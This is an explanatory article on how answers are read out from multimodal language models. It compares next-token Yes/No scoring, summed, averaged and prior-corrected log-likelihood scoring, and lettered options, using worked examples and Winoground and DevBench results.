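# Next-token prediction and log-likelihood scoring as ways to read answers from multimodal language models

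## Two ways to get an answer from a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model takes in pictures as well as text and produces text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the input so far. To test such a model on a question with a right answer, an evaluator needs a rule, called the readout, that turns those probabilities into a choice. The readout covers the wording of the prompt, the pieces of text whose probabilities count, and the method for choosing between them. The same model can score quite differently on the same questions depending on which readout the evaluator uses.

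One picture shows a tree in a shopping cart, and another shows a shopping cart in a tree. The task is to say which picture fits the caption "the tree is in the shopping cart". Detecting a tree and a cart doesn't help a model, since both pictures contain both. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses these scenes to introduce a set of 400 test examples, each with two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order.

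In a next-token readout, the evaluator asks the model directly whether a caption matches each of two pictures. The evaluator supplies the first picture and a prompt that states the caption and ends "Does the caption match the image? Answer Yes or No." The evaluator then measures how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" as the next word, repeats this with the second picture, and picks the picture with the stronger preference for "Yes" over "No".

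In a log-likelihood readout, the evaluator gives the model a picture and the request "Describe this image", puts the caption where the description would go, and calculates, word by word, how probable the model makes that caption. The picture that makes the caption more probable is taken as the model's answer, so the evaluator doesn't need to ask the model about matching. Both prompts come from *DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which compared the two readouts.

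### From a picture to a probability

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, but pictures need converting first. In the most common design, a separate network called the vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A connecting network then converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on these models, calls the results visual tokens. LLaVA, an early open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used a single matrix of trainable numbers as the connecting network. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token.

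A picture usually takes up far more tokens than its caption. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens, and doubling its width and height raises that to 1,024. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists settings that cap the number at values from 70 to 1,120.

Not every current model follows this design. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps visual tokens out of the text sequence. Its language model accesses them through special layers, which make up one in every four. Other models drop the encoder and feed patches almost directly into the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared the options using the same data and equal computing budgets. An encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as a pretrained one, but models without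 an encoder did worse on questions about pictures, especially on reading text and charts. These design differences don't directly matter for the readouts, which need only a model that gives probabilities for the next token based on a picture and some text.

Those probabilities start out as logits. A logit is a raw score, positive or negative, and the model computes one for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For a token *v* with logit *z*<sub>v</sub>, where *w* runs over the whole vocabulary:

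$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

Suppose that for the picture of the tree in the cart the logits are 4.1 for "Yes" and 2.9 for "No", and for the other picture 3.8 and 3.0. (These numbers, like those in the table below, are invented.) "Yes" leads by 1.2 for the first picture and 0.8 for the second, so the next-token readout correctly picks the first. If "Yes" and "No" were the only tokens in the vocabulary, softmax would give "Yes" probabilities of 77% and 69%, respectively.

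The log-likelihood readout uses the same machinery at every position in the caption. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, give the standard formula, which for a caption of *L* tokens comes to:

$$P(\text{caption}\mid\text{picture})=\prod_{i=1}^{L} p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\text{picture})$$

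For the example, taking each word as one token:

| Picture | the | tree | is | in | the | shopping | cart | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree in cart | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0032 |
| Cart in tree | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0002 |

The caption is about seventeen times as probable given the first picture, so this readout also gives the correct answer. Products of probabilities shrink fast as texts get longer, so evaluators add logarithms instead, which leaves the order unchanged. Here the total is −5.7 for the first picture and −8.5 for the second, and the higher total is the first. Most of the difference comes from "tree" and "shopping". The last word adds none, because "cart" is likely to follow "shopping" whatever the picture shows.

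As is usual, the models of Brown and colleagues are trained to predict text tokens but not visual ones. Such a model can assign a probability to a caption given a picture, but not to a picture given a caption. To choose between two pictures, the evaluator has to score the same caption once with each picture.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Whether "Yes" or "No" is a natural next token depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text, in this case text that accompanies pictures. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and suitable responses. Liu and colleagues did both kinds of training in sequence. They first used 595,000 image–caption pairs to adjust only the connecting matrix, then used 158,000 instructions with responses to adjust the language model as well. Both stages trained the model to make the target text more probable,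 but the target changed from captions to replies.

Caption scoring measures exactly what a base model's training optimised. Models learn to answer yes-or-no questions during instruction tuning, and a base model may well continue such a prompt with another question. Brown and colleagues therefore scored captions by likelihood before instruction tuning and used visual questions only after it. The models without an encoder did clearly worse on the visual questions. On the caption test, where a model must assign a higher likelihood to a correct caption than to a subtly altered one, all the designs scored within about 1.5 percentage points of each other on the main subsets. This difference between the results can't safely be attributed to the readout alone, since the two tests also used different items and the models were at different stages of training.

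The distinction between base and post-trained models has also blurred. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists visual question answering among the data for the main pretraining stage, which comes before supervised fine-tuning, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning. Such a base model has already been trained on many questions with their answers.

Instruction-tuned models take input in a chat format, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the reply begins, while base models take plain text. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) therefore gives the base version of Gemma 4 12B raw text and the instruction-tuned version the chat format. This is sensible, but it means that a difference between the two versions could come from either the tuning or the format.

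### Letting the model write

The third readout is generate-and-parse, in which the model writes a reply and the evaluator extracts the answer from it, often with a simple search for a word or letter. *The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task* (2023) took a similar approach, recasting Winoground as a choice question for GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time. In *Prompting Large Vision-Language Models for Compositional Reasoning* (2024), a model also writes out its selection, and string matching then extracts it.

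For a one-word answer, this is similar to the next-token readout. The simplest way to generate text is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Softmax keeps logits in order, so the most probable token is also the one with the highest logit. If the model has to say "Yes" or "No" about one picture, generating a single token greedily gives the same answer as comparing the two logits, unless a token outside the answer set has the highest logit. Suppose "The" has a logit of 5.0 in the example above. The model then begins a sentence, perhaps "The caption matches", and a parser that checks the first word for "Yes" or "No" finds neither. The next-token readout still returns "Yes", by 4.1 to 2.9, because it compares only the logits for "Yes" and "No".

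Evaluators must decide how to handle items where parsing fails. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal images that includes multimodal models, uses the probability that the first token is "yes" as its score, allowing for variants with a capital letter, a leading space or a line break. It excludes any row without a valid parsed yes-or-no label from the calculation. This avoids guessing at missing labels, but two models that fail on different rows are then scored on slightly different sets of items.

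The equivalence also holds only for one picture at a time. In the invented example, "Yes" scores higher than "No" for both pictures, so greedy generation gives "Yes" twice and doesn't distinguish the pictures. The evaluator can choose between them by comparing the margins, 1.2 and 0.8. With only the written answers, the evaluator would have to show both pictures together and ask for a choice, which is a different task. Some models, including one variant of Qwen3-VL, also write out their reasoning before they answer, so a readout that inspects only the first token will miss the answer.

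### Why a matching score has to be constructed

An earlier family of vision-language models largely avoided these problems. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists measures how nearly they point in the same direction. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs in large batches. Within each batch of *N* pairs, training raised the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowered that of the *N*² − *N* mismatched ones. Models trained this way are called contrastive, and their output is already an image–text matching score. For the tree and the cart, an evaluator computes two similarities and takes the larger.

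Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the words of an image's caption. It learned to recognise standard image categories three times more slowly than a simpler predictor that ignored word order, and switching that simpler predictor to matching images with captions made it another four times as efficient. They dropped word prediction because it was too inefficient to train, and the matching task produced, as a by-product, a ready-made score for how well an image and a text fit together.

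CLIP's ready-made scores can be unreliable. Winoground's image score credits an example only if the model picks the right picture for both captions, so guessing earns 25%. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) lists 11.5% for a CLIP model and 88.5% for people. The paper attributes the weakness to CLIP's text encoder, which can treat a caption as an unordered bag of words.

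Generative models produce text, not a score for how well a caption matches an image. Winoground's scoring rule requires such a score for every caption-image pair, so researchers have to construct one. Lin and colleagues used the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows the text, which is a next-token readout. Their scores were two to five times those of CLIP and similar baselines. They describe their method as an extension of an earlier log-likelihood method, which used the probability of the caption given the image. Both methods are used to grade image generators.

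The choice of method depends partly on access to the model. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) mentions caption probability as a way to test generative models on Winoground, but says it is often unavailable because companies run large models on private servers. It also reports that FLAVA, which has two built-in ways of relating image and text, scored 9.00 on Winoground by contrastive similarity and 14.25 by its trained matching score. So even when a model has built-in scores, the evaluator can still have to choose between them. For generative models, Tan and colleagues saw limited consensus in 2024 on how to obtain a score, and presented their own two methods as exploratory.

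### Accuracy and human-likeness

An evaluator may want to know how often a model is right, or how closely its choices resemble people's. These can come apart. Take four items, the last of which also defeats half of all people:

- Model A gets items 1, 2 and 3 right and misses item 4.
- Model B gets items 2, 3 and 4 right and misses item 1, which every person gets right.

A and B are both 75% accurate, but only A makes errors where people do. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, whereas human-likeness is measured by comparing the distribution of the model's choices over the options with the human distribution for each item.

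Tan and colleagues tested contrastive and similar models that score images directly. They used a vocabulary task in which children and adults heard a word and chose among four pictures. FLAVA was right on 94.1% of the items and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, on 92.4%. On a measure of distance from the human choices, where zero means an identical spread, FLAVA scored 0.197 and SigLIP 0.612. Across the other models, higher accuracy mostly went with closer resemblance to people, but SigLIP's distance could not have been predicted from its accuracy.

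Comparing a model's judgments with people's also requires a graded output from the model. Thrush and colleagues had at least ten crowd workers judge every pairing of picture and caption, and used the share who said that the two matched as the human score. An evaluator can compare a score like 70% with logits or log probabilities, which are already graded. A single written "Yes" is not, so an evaluator using written answers has to sample many of them to recover a spread.

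## What each readout computes and why the two can disagree

A next-token readout measures how the model answers a question about a caption, while a log-likelihood readout measures how probable the caption is as a description of the picture. Many disagreements between the two arise because a true caption can still be improbable if it is long, oddly worded or about a minor detail.

### The next-token score

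For a prompt that asks for "Yes" or "No", the next-token readout subtracts one logit from the other. Let *Z* be the total that softmax divides by. The log probability of "Yes" is its logit minus log *Z*, and the same goes for "No". Subtracting removes log *Z*:

$$\log p(\text{Yes})-\log p(\text{No})=(z_{\text{Yes}}-\log Z)-(z_{\text{No}}-\log Z)=z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}$$

An evaluator gets exactly the same margin from logits as from log probabilities, however much probability the model assigns to the rest of the vocabulary.

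The log odds of "Yes" is a different quantity, because it compares "Yes" with everything else the model might produce, including tokens that aren't answers. If *r* is the probability of all tokens other than "Yes" and "No", then:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{1-p(\text{Yes})}=z_{\text{Yes}}-z_{\text{No}}-\log\left(1+\frac{r}{p(\text{No})}\right)$$

The last term is negligible only when *r* is much smaller than p(No), which may itself be small. In the earlier invented example, the logits were 4.1 for "Yes", 2.9 for "No" and 5.0 for "The". If we ignore all other tokens, the model gives "The" a probability of 65%, "Yes" 27% and "No" 8%. The margin is +1.2, but the log odds of "Yes" are −1.0.

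The choice between these quantities can change which picture ranks higher. Suppose that the second picture has logits of 3.8 for "Yes", 3.0 for "No" and 3.0 for "The". Its margin is only 0.8, but its probability of "Yes" is 53%, so it ranks below the first picture by margin and above it by probability.

Lin and colleagues match images with text using VQAScore, which is the probability that a model answers "Yes". They also tried ranking by a low probability of "No". If the two words took all the probability, these rankings would be identical. On Winoground, their model CLIP-FlanT5 had similar group scores with both methods, 46.0% by "Yes" and 46.3% by "No". The group score counts an example only if every caption and image choice in it is right. But when the prompt asked for "correct" or "wrong", the same model scored 18.0% by "Correct" and 36.0% by "Wrong". Other outputs must have taken a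 share of the probability that varied between image-text pairs.

The total probability of the permitted answers depends heavily on the model. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave text-only models sentences about drawing a marble from a bag of, for example, blue and red marbles. They added up the probabilities of the two colour words as the next word, including variants with a capital letter or a leading space. Eight base models put between 30% and 54% on the two words, so the margin between two answer tokens may describe only a small part of what a base model was likely to write. The instruction-tuned versions put between 54% and 100% on them, but tuning may not explain the whole increase, since those models also received instructions about the task.

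### Three ways to score a text

The simplest log-likelihood score is the sum introduced earlier. For a text of *L* tokens:

$$S(\text{text}\mid\text{image})=\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1},\text{image})$$

A log probability is never above zero, so every extra token lowers the sum or at best leaves it unchanged. This puts long texts at a disadvantage. The length-averaged score divides by the number of tokens:

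$$A(\text{text}\mid\text{image})=\frac{S(\text{text}\mid\text{image})}{L}$$

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) defines both summed and average log-likelihood scores for a set of 1,500 university mathematics questions. It reports results with the average because the sum would favour short options such as "(0,0)" over longer ones such as "no stationary points".

The prior-corrected score subtracts the log probability of the same text without the image:

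$$C(\text{text}\mid\text{image})=S(\text{text}\mid\text{image})-\log p(\text{text})$$

It measures how much the picture raises the probability of the text, so a text gets no credit for being common.

In the following invented example, the picture shows a corgi and each word is one token. Both captions begin with the same word in the same context, so that word has the same log probability in each.

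| Caption | Token log probabilities | Sum | Average | Text-only sum | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | −0.9, −1.9 | −2.8 | −1.4 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| a Pembroke Welsh corgi | −0.9, −2.5, −0.3, −0.3 | −4.0 | −1.0 | −12.0 | +8.0 |

The cat ranks first under the sum, and the corgi ranks first under both the average and the prior-corrected score. All three scores use the same model probabilities and differ only in the arithmetic applied to them.

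The average gets this item right partly by luck. "Welsh" and "corgi" are easy to predict after "Pembroke", so they raise the average. A stock phrase at the end of a wrong caption would raise its average in the same way. Prior correction is less affected by this, because a stock phrase is also easy to predict without the picture.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, offer two explanations for why averaging often works. The first is that softmax may give too much probability to irrelevant tokens at each step, which lowers the score of a longer text more than it should. The second is that length may stand in for the prior. Tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies whose tokens are about equally frequent, so a text with more tokens tends to be rarer. If so, averaging is a crude correction for the prior that divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens instead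 of subtracting the log prior.

### When the language prior cancels

The prior-corrected score comes from splitting the log-likelihood in two. Adding and subtracting log p(text) changes nothing:

$$\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{image})=\log p(\text{text})+\log\frac{p(\text{text}\mid\text{image})}{p(\text{text})}$$

The first term is the language prior, which doesn't involve the image. The second is an association term called pointwise mutual information, which is positive if the image makes the text more probable and negative if the image makes the text less probable.

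Now compare one text across two images. The prior is the same number on both sides, so it drops out:

$$\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{image}_1)-\log p(\text{text}\mid\text{image}_2)=\log\frac{p(\text{text}\mid\text{image}_1)}{p(\text{text})}-\log\frac{p(\text{text}\mid\text{image}_2)}{p(\text{text})}$$

The text also has the same length with each image, so dividing by *L* can't change the order. The sum, the average and the prior-corrected score are always highest for the same image. DEVBENCH's vocabulary task has this design, with one word and four pictures.

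With two texts and one image, the difference keeps a prior term:

$$\log p(\text{text}_1\mid\text{image})-\log p(\text{text}_2\mid\text{image})=\log\frac{p(\text{text}_1)}{p(\text{text}_2)}+\left[\text{assoc}(\text{text}_1)-\text{assoc}(\text{text}_2)\right]$$

Here assoc is the association term between each text and the image. If one text is much more common than the other, the prior can outweigh the image's contribution, as it does for the cat in the example. This can distort results on multiple-choice benchmarks such as SEED-Bench, which compares several answers for one image.

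In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested BLIP, an image-captioning model from 2022, on random samples of its training data. Given 1,000 image–caption pairs, BLIP's caption probabilities identified the right picture for 93.1% of the captions, but the right caption for only 37.1% of the pictures. Correcting for the prior raised the second figure to 71.7%. The model and the pairs were the same in both directions, so most of the apparent failure to match captions with pictures came from a bias toward common captions.

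Comparing a caption's probability across pictures cancels the text's prior but ignores the prior probability of each picture. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a caption belongs to a given picture depends on p(text | image) multiplied by that picture's prior probability. Choosing the picture with the highest caption probability is therefore the best rule only if all the pictures were equally likely to begin with. A test that makes each picture the right answer equally often meets that condition.

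Similarly, with the next-token readout, a model may lean towards "Yes" on certain questions whatever the picture shows. If this lean adds a fixed amount to the margin for a given question, it cancels when the evaluator compares several pictures using the same question. It doesn't cancel when the evaluator compares several captions, because each caption makes a different question, or when the evaluator needs a verdict on one picture. The lean can be large. Lin and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 successor to LLaVA, on questions derived from Winoground captions, and it answered "Yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "No".

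### The two readouts on Winoground

Winoground tests both designs on the same pictures. Besides the image score, it has a text score, which counts an example as correct only if the model picks the right caption for both pictures. A readout that used only the language prior would pick the same caption for both and score zero.

VisualGPTScore is the log-likelihood readout that Lin and colleagues proposed. It is the length-averaged score with the logarithm undone, which leaves the order unchanged. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5, with and without prior correction. The VQAScore paper, by an overlapping team, applied the next-token readout to LLaVA-1.5 too. The scores, in per cent, were:

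| Readout | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGPTScore | 36.3 | 37.0 | 24.8 |
| VisualGPTScore, prior-corrected | 44.3 | 37.0 | 27.5 |
| VQAScore | 45.5 | 41.3 | 29.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

Prior correction raised the text score by eight points and left the image score unchanged, as it must algebraically. It cut the next-token readout's lead on text from 9.2 points to 1.2, or about five of the 400 examples. So on this test, most of the gap between the readouts in choosing captions came from the language prior. The readouts still differed by 4.3 points in choosing pictures, where the prior plays no part, but that is only about 17 examples and could be due to chance.

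These results are from 2024, and other models have long since surpassed the one tested. Even then, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice between these readouts did. With VQAScore, CLIP-FlanT5 scored 60.0% on text and 57.5% on images, while people scored 89.5% on text.

The VQAScore results also show how much a next-token readout depends on training. Lin and colleagues trained four models on captions alone, and then on visual questions as well. Group scores computed from p("Yes") ranged from 0.8% to 11.0% after the caption training, all below the 16.7% expected from guessing, and from 21.8% to 46.0% after the visual questions. The extra training may have taught the models something about matching, but it also taught them the answer format. A low next-token score from a model trained only on captions therefore doesn't show that the model can't match captions with pictures.

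The wording of the question also affects the score. Across 16 wordings, LLaVA-1.5's group score ranged from 18.2% to 35.0%, a larger spread than the gap between the two readouts in the table. CLIP-FlanT5's score varied less, from 40.8% to 46.5%.

Scoring written answers lowered the same model's results far more. With the same question, CLIP-FlanT5 had a group score of 46.0% by the probability of "Yes", but only 15.3% when the evaluators checked whether it wrote "Yes". Its text and image scores from written answers were also 15.3%, because a written answer is either "Yes" or not, and Winoground gives no credit for ties. To choose the right caption for both pictures, the model has to write "Yes" for the two true pairings and something else for the two false ones. Any example that earns the text score therefore earns the image and group scores too.

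### When the language prior helps

Prior correction sounds like the removal of an error, but whether the prior is an error depends on how the test was built. Lin and colleagues show this with a short derivation. They assume that things look the same in the training data and in the test, so that p(image | text) doesn't change, but that some captions are more common in one than in the other. Bayes' rule then gives:

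$$p_{\text{test}}(\text{text}\mid\text{image})\propto p_{\text{train}}(\text{text}\mid\text{image})\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(\text{text})}{p_{\text{train}}(\text{text})}$$

If captions are as common in the test as in training, the fraction is one and the uncorrected likelihood is the right score. If all captions in the test are equally likely, the right score divides by the training prior. A number α between 0 and 1 covers the cases in between:

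$$C_\alpha(\text{text}\mid\text{image})=S(\text{text}\mid\text{image})-\alpha\log p(\text{text})$$

An α of 0 means no correction, and 1 means full correction. In the invented corgi example, any α above about 0.13 changes the choice from the cat to the corgi.

Some benchmarks make wrong captions by scrambling the words of right ones, which produces text that nobody would write. In one part of ARO, a 2022 benchmark, the model has to pick the original caption of a photograph from five candidates. OPT, a language model that takes no images, picked it 98.6% of the time. VisualGPTScore with BLIP scored 99.5%, which is almost no evidence that BLIP used the photographs, since OPT did nearly as well without them. Full prior correction lowered BLIP's score to 44.5%.

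SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, has wrong captions that a language model wrote to sound natural. The correction should help more here, but the results were mixed. On items made by swapping words, BLIP scored 91.0% without correction, 85.5% with full correction and 92.4% with the best α. With meaningless noise in place of the picture, it still scored 77.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the natural-sounding captions had made the prior less useful but had not removed its usefulness entirely.

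So α encodes an assumption about the test, and choosing it well takes labelled examples from that test. Two laboratories that tune α separately are no longer using the same readout. Full correction is also known to inflate the scores of rare texts.

The prior must also be estimated, because a multimodal model has no built-in probability for a text without an image. Lin and colleagues average the text's probability over images of random noise, and report that one to three can be enough. With BLIP on Winoground, three noise images gave a text score of about 36%, slightly better than with 1,000 real training images. For text-only models, Holtzman and colleagues found that an answer's probability without any context varied wildly, so they use a short neutral opening instead, such as "because" for a question about causes. A prior-corrected score is fully specified only if the evaluator states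 what replaced the image or question.

### Surface-form competition

Language models spread their probability over every possible string, and many strings mean the same thing. One question in the CommonsenseQA benchmark asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option. A model that interprets the question correctly may well assign more probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed. That probability doesn't count toward "whirlpool bath", so the listed but wrong "puddle" can score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition.

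The same effect could occur in the corgi example. After "a", the model gives "cat" 15% and "Pembroke" 8%. The remaining 77% goes to other words, and in a real model much of it might go to "corgi" and "dog". The listed caption could then get a low score even though most of the probability is on words for the same animal.

A useful bound on the damage comes from Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. Add up the probabilities of all the listed options. Whatever is left over is the most that unlisted synonyms could hold. If the leftover is smaller than the lead of the top option over the runner-up, competition can't have changed the answer:

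$$1-\sum_{\text{options}}p(\text{option})<p(\text{first})-p(\text{second})$$

In their illustration, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would rise only to 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath". An evaluator can run this check on each item without knowing any of the synonyms. It is rarely informative for full captions, because their probabilities are so small that almost all of the total is left over.

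Holtzman and colleagues proposed prior correction as the remedy, on the grounds that a rare phrasing such as "whirlpool bath" has a low prior and so gets a large upward adjustment. They compared the scores on 16 sets of text-only questions. For each size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, prior correction was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets. The exceptions are instructive. For the largest GPT-3, accuracy in per cent was:

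| Test | Sum | Average | Prior-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

HellaSwag's wrong endings were machine-written and are often odd even without their context, so a readout that discards the prior loses useful evidence, much as it does on ARO. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, and their high prior helps the model choose them. No single formula is correct for every test, and on OpenBookQA the choice of formula changed the same model's score by 25 points.

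Scoring one fixed text in several contexts avoids having to choose between the sum, the average and the prior-corrected score. COPA asks, for example, whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items, so that the model scored "the bar closed" after each possible cause. All three scores then gave identical accuracy for each of the eight models tested. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log probability of the right answer from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but left it at about −12 in the reversed version.

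They conclude that reversing the items eliminates surface-form competition. The identical accuracies aren't evidence of this, because they follow from the algebra for any model. Comparing pictures against one text cancels the text's general rarity, but the share of probability it loses to better descriptions can still differ between pictures. For example, if one picture shows a corgi that the model recognises well, most of the probability may go to "a corgi". The text "a dog" may then get less probability than it does for a picture of a fox that the model can't identify.

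Prior correction doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to select the option whose synonyms have the highest combined probability. It also creates a new kind of competition by penalizing answers that have a high prior because they suit many different questions.

### Tying letters to options

The obvious way to avoid the problem of synonyms is to list the options in the prompt, label them A to D and compare the probabilities of the four letters as next tokens. Each candidate is then one token long, so length can't affect the comparison, and an option's wording no longer has to be probable text for the option to score well. In experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues, the letters received nearly all the probability in all six models after one worked example.

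Answering with a letter demands more of the model than scoring a caption, which only requires assigning the caption a high probability. To answer with a letter, the model has to compare the options, choose one, identify its letter and predict that letter as the next token. It might compare the options well but still fail to produce the matching letter.

Wiegreffe and colleagues offer indirect evidence that this happens. They tested prompts with no options, a plain list of options and lettered options on three text-only question sets. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when they saw no options, even though the listed answers then received the least probability. On one of the sets, MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and the probability on the listed answers was −0.84 for both models. For two tuned models, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3 text-davinci-003, it was close to +1,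 and they needed to see the options to score well. The base models' lower accuracy with options fits a failure to tie letters to options, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a lettered list looks less like ordinary text than a plain question does. Distinguishing the two would take a test that asks for the letter of an option the model has already been told to pick.

A model may also favour the letter "A" before it has seen the question, or favour whichever option comes first. These preferences don't cancel, because the comparison is between different letters. Suppose a picture gives "corgi" a 0.5-logit advantage over "cat", and the model's preference for "A" adds 0.8 logits to whichever option has that letter. The corgi then wins by 1.3 as option A but loses by 0.3 as option B. Averaging its margin over the two orders recovers the 0.5.

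In practice, a model's preference for an option's position can depend on the wording, so it isn't always a fixed bonus. In the marble sentences of Lovering and colleagues, which name the options without labelling them with letters, GPT-4o-mini often chose the first colour mentioned and Llama-3.1-8B the second, regardless of how many marbles there were of each. But GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the first colour when "white" came second, and the colour with more marbles when "white" came first. Averaging over orders would remove only the part of such a preference that stays the same when the options swap places. These were text-only models, so the size of the effect may differ in multimodal ones.

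When a log-likelihood readout scores each option in its own prompt, the order of the options cannot affect the scores. Raimondi and colleagues give this as one reason for using the method, along with not having to parse written replies. Order can affect the scores if the prompt also lists all the options before the evaluator scores their texts.

### What instruction tuning may do to the probabilities

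Instruction tuning generally puts more probability on the permitted answers, which helps any readout based on answer tokens, but it can also concentrate that probability on one of them. When a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, a calibrated model would give "red" a probability of 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. Across the open models that Lovering and colleagues tested both with and without tuning, probability was much less evenly spread over the colour words after tuning. Average entropy was 0.50 bits lower, and the maximum for two options is one bit.

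If tuning only multiplied every margin by the same factor, accuracy would stay the same because the options would keep their order, but human-likeness would change. A margin of 1.0 between two options corresponds to a split of 73% to 27%, and doubling it gives 88% to 12%. If people split 70 to 30, the original model matches them much more closely, even though both versions choose the same option. An evaluator who compares raw probabilities with human choices is therefore partly measuring how much tuning has concentrated the model's output.

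Tuning may also change the order, in ways that are harder to predict. A chat model is trained to reply in full sentences, so a bare caption may become less probable as a reply even when the model can identify what the picture shows. Part of that drop is the same for every picture and cancels when pictures are compared on a single caption. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, compared readouts on questions about irony, humour and other indirect language. Comparing labels worked best for three of their four text-only models. The fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, did best when it wrote freely. They suggest that tuning on human feedback may have made its log probabilities less reliable, but they didn't compare it with an untuned version.

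Wiegreffe and colleagues found that prior correction always raised accuracy when the prompt left out the answer options, but generally lowered it for the strongest tuned models when the prompt listed them. They recommend it for base models prompted without the options, but not for tuned models prompted with lettered options. They had no directly comparable base and tuned models, so the difference could come from overall ability as much as from tuning.

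### Which distortions affect which readout

The table separates the two forms of the next-token readout and the two designs for the log-likelihood readout.

| Distortion | Next-token, Yes/No | Next-token, letters | Log-likelihood, one text and several images | Log-likelihood, several texts and one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language prior | Indirect, through the wording of the question | Indirect, through the listed options | Cancels | Yes |
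| Text length | No direct effect | No direct effect | Cancels | Yes; the sum favours short texts |
| Surface-form competition | Only among variants such as "Yes" and "yes" | Only among variants of a letter | Mostly cancels | Yes |
| Probability on tokens outside the answer set | Changes p("Yes"), not the margin | Changes raw probabilities, not the order of the letters | Not applicable | Not applicable |
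| Lean towards "Yes" | Yes for one picture or several captions; a fixed lean cancels across pictures | No | No | No |
| Letter-to-option binding | No | Yes | No | No |
| Option-order preference | Only if the prompt shows several pictures or captions together | Yes | No, if each image has its own prompt | Only if the prompt lists the options |
| Sharper probabilities after tuning | Changes the spread, not necessarily the choice | Changes the spread, not necessarily the choice | Changes the spread, not necessarily the choice | Changes the spread, not necessarily the choice |

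## DevBench: both readouts compared with children's and adults' choices

DevBench consists of seven language tasks and records of how children and adults responded to the same material, so it can measure both a model's accuracy and how closely its choices resemble people's. Tan and colleagues designed it around models that score a text against an image directly, but they also tested five generative models on four of the tasks. They used both next-token and log-likelihood readouts for each generative model.

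The two readouts gave very different results. On a vocabulary task, TinyLLaVA, a small instruction-tuned model, was right 95.8% of the time with the next-token readout and 46.2% with the log-likelihood readout. Kosmos-2, a Microsoft model from 2023, did better with the log-likelihood readout (47.9%) than with the next-token readout (25.2%).

### The tasks and the human data

In the looking-while-listening task, a young child sees two pictures and hears a word that names one of them, while researchers record where the child looks. In the visual vocabulary task, participants choose which of four pictures matches a word. In the Test for Reception of Grammar, they choose which of four pictures matches a whole sentence, and the wrong pictures show what a listener might imagine if they misunderstood its grammar. The fourth task uses part of Winoground.

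| Task | What the model compares | Chance | Number of choices | Where 95% of guessers would score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking-while-listening | Two pictures for a word | 50% | 76 | 39–61% |
| Visual vocabulary | Four pictures for a word | 25% | 119 | 17–33% |
| Test for Reception of Grammar | Four pictures for a sentence | 25% | 78 | 15–35% |
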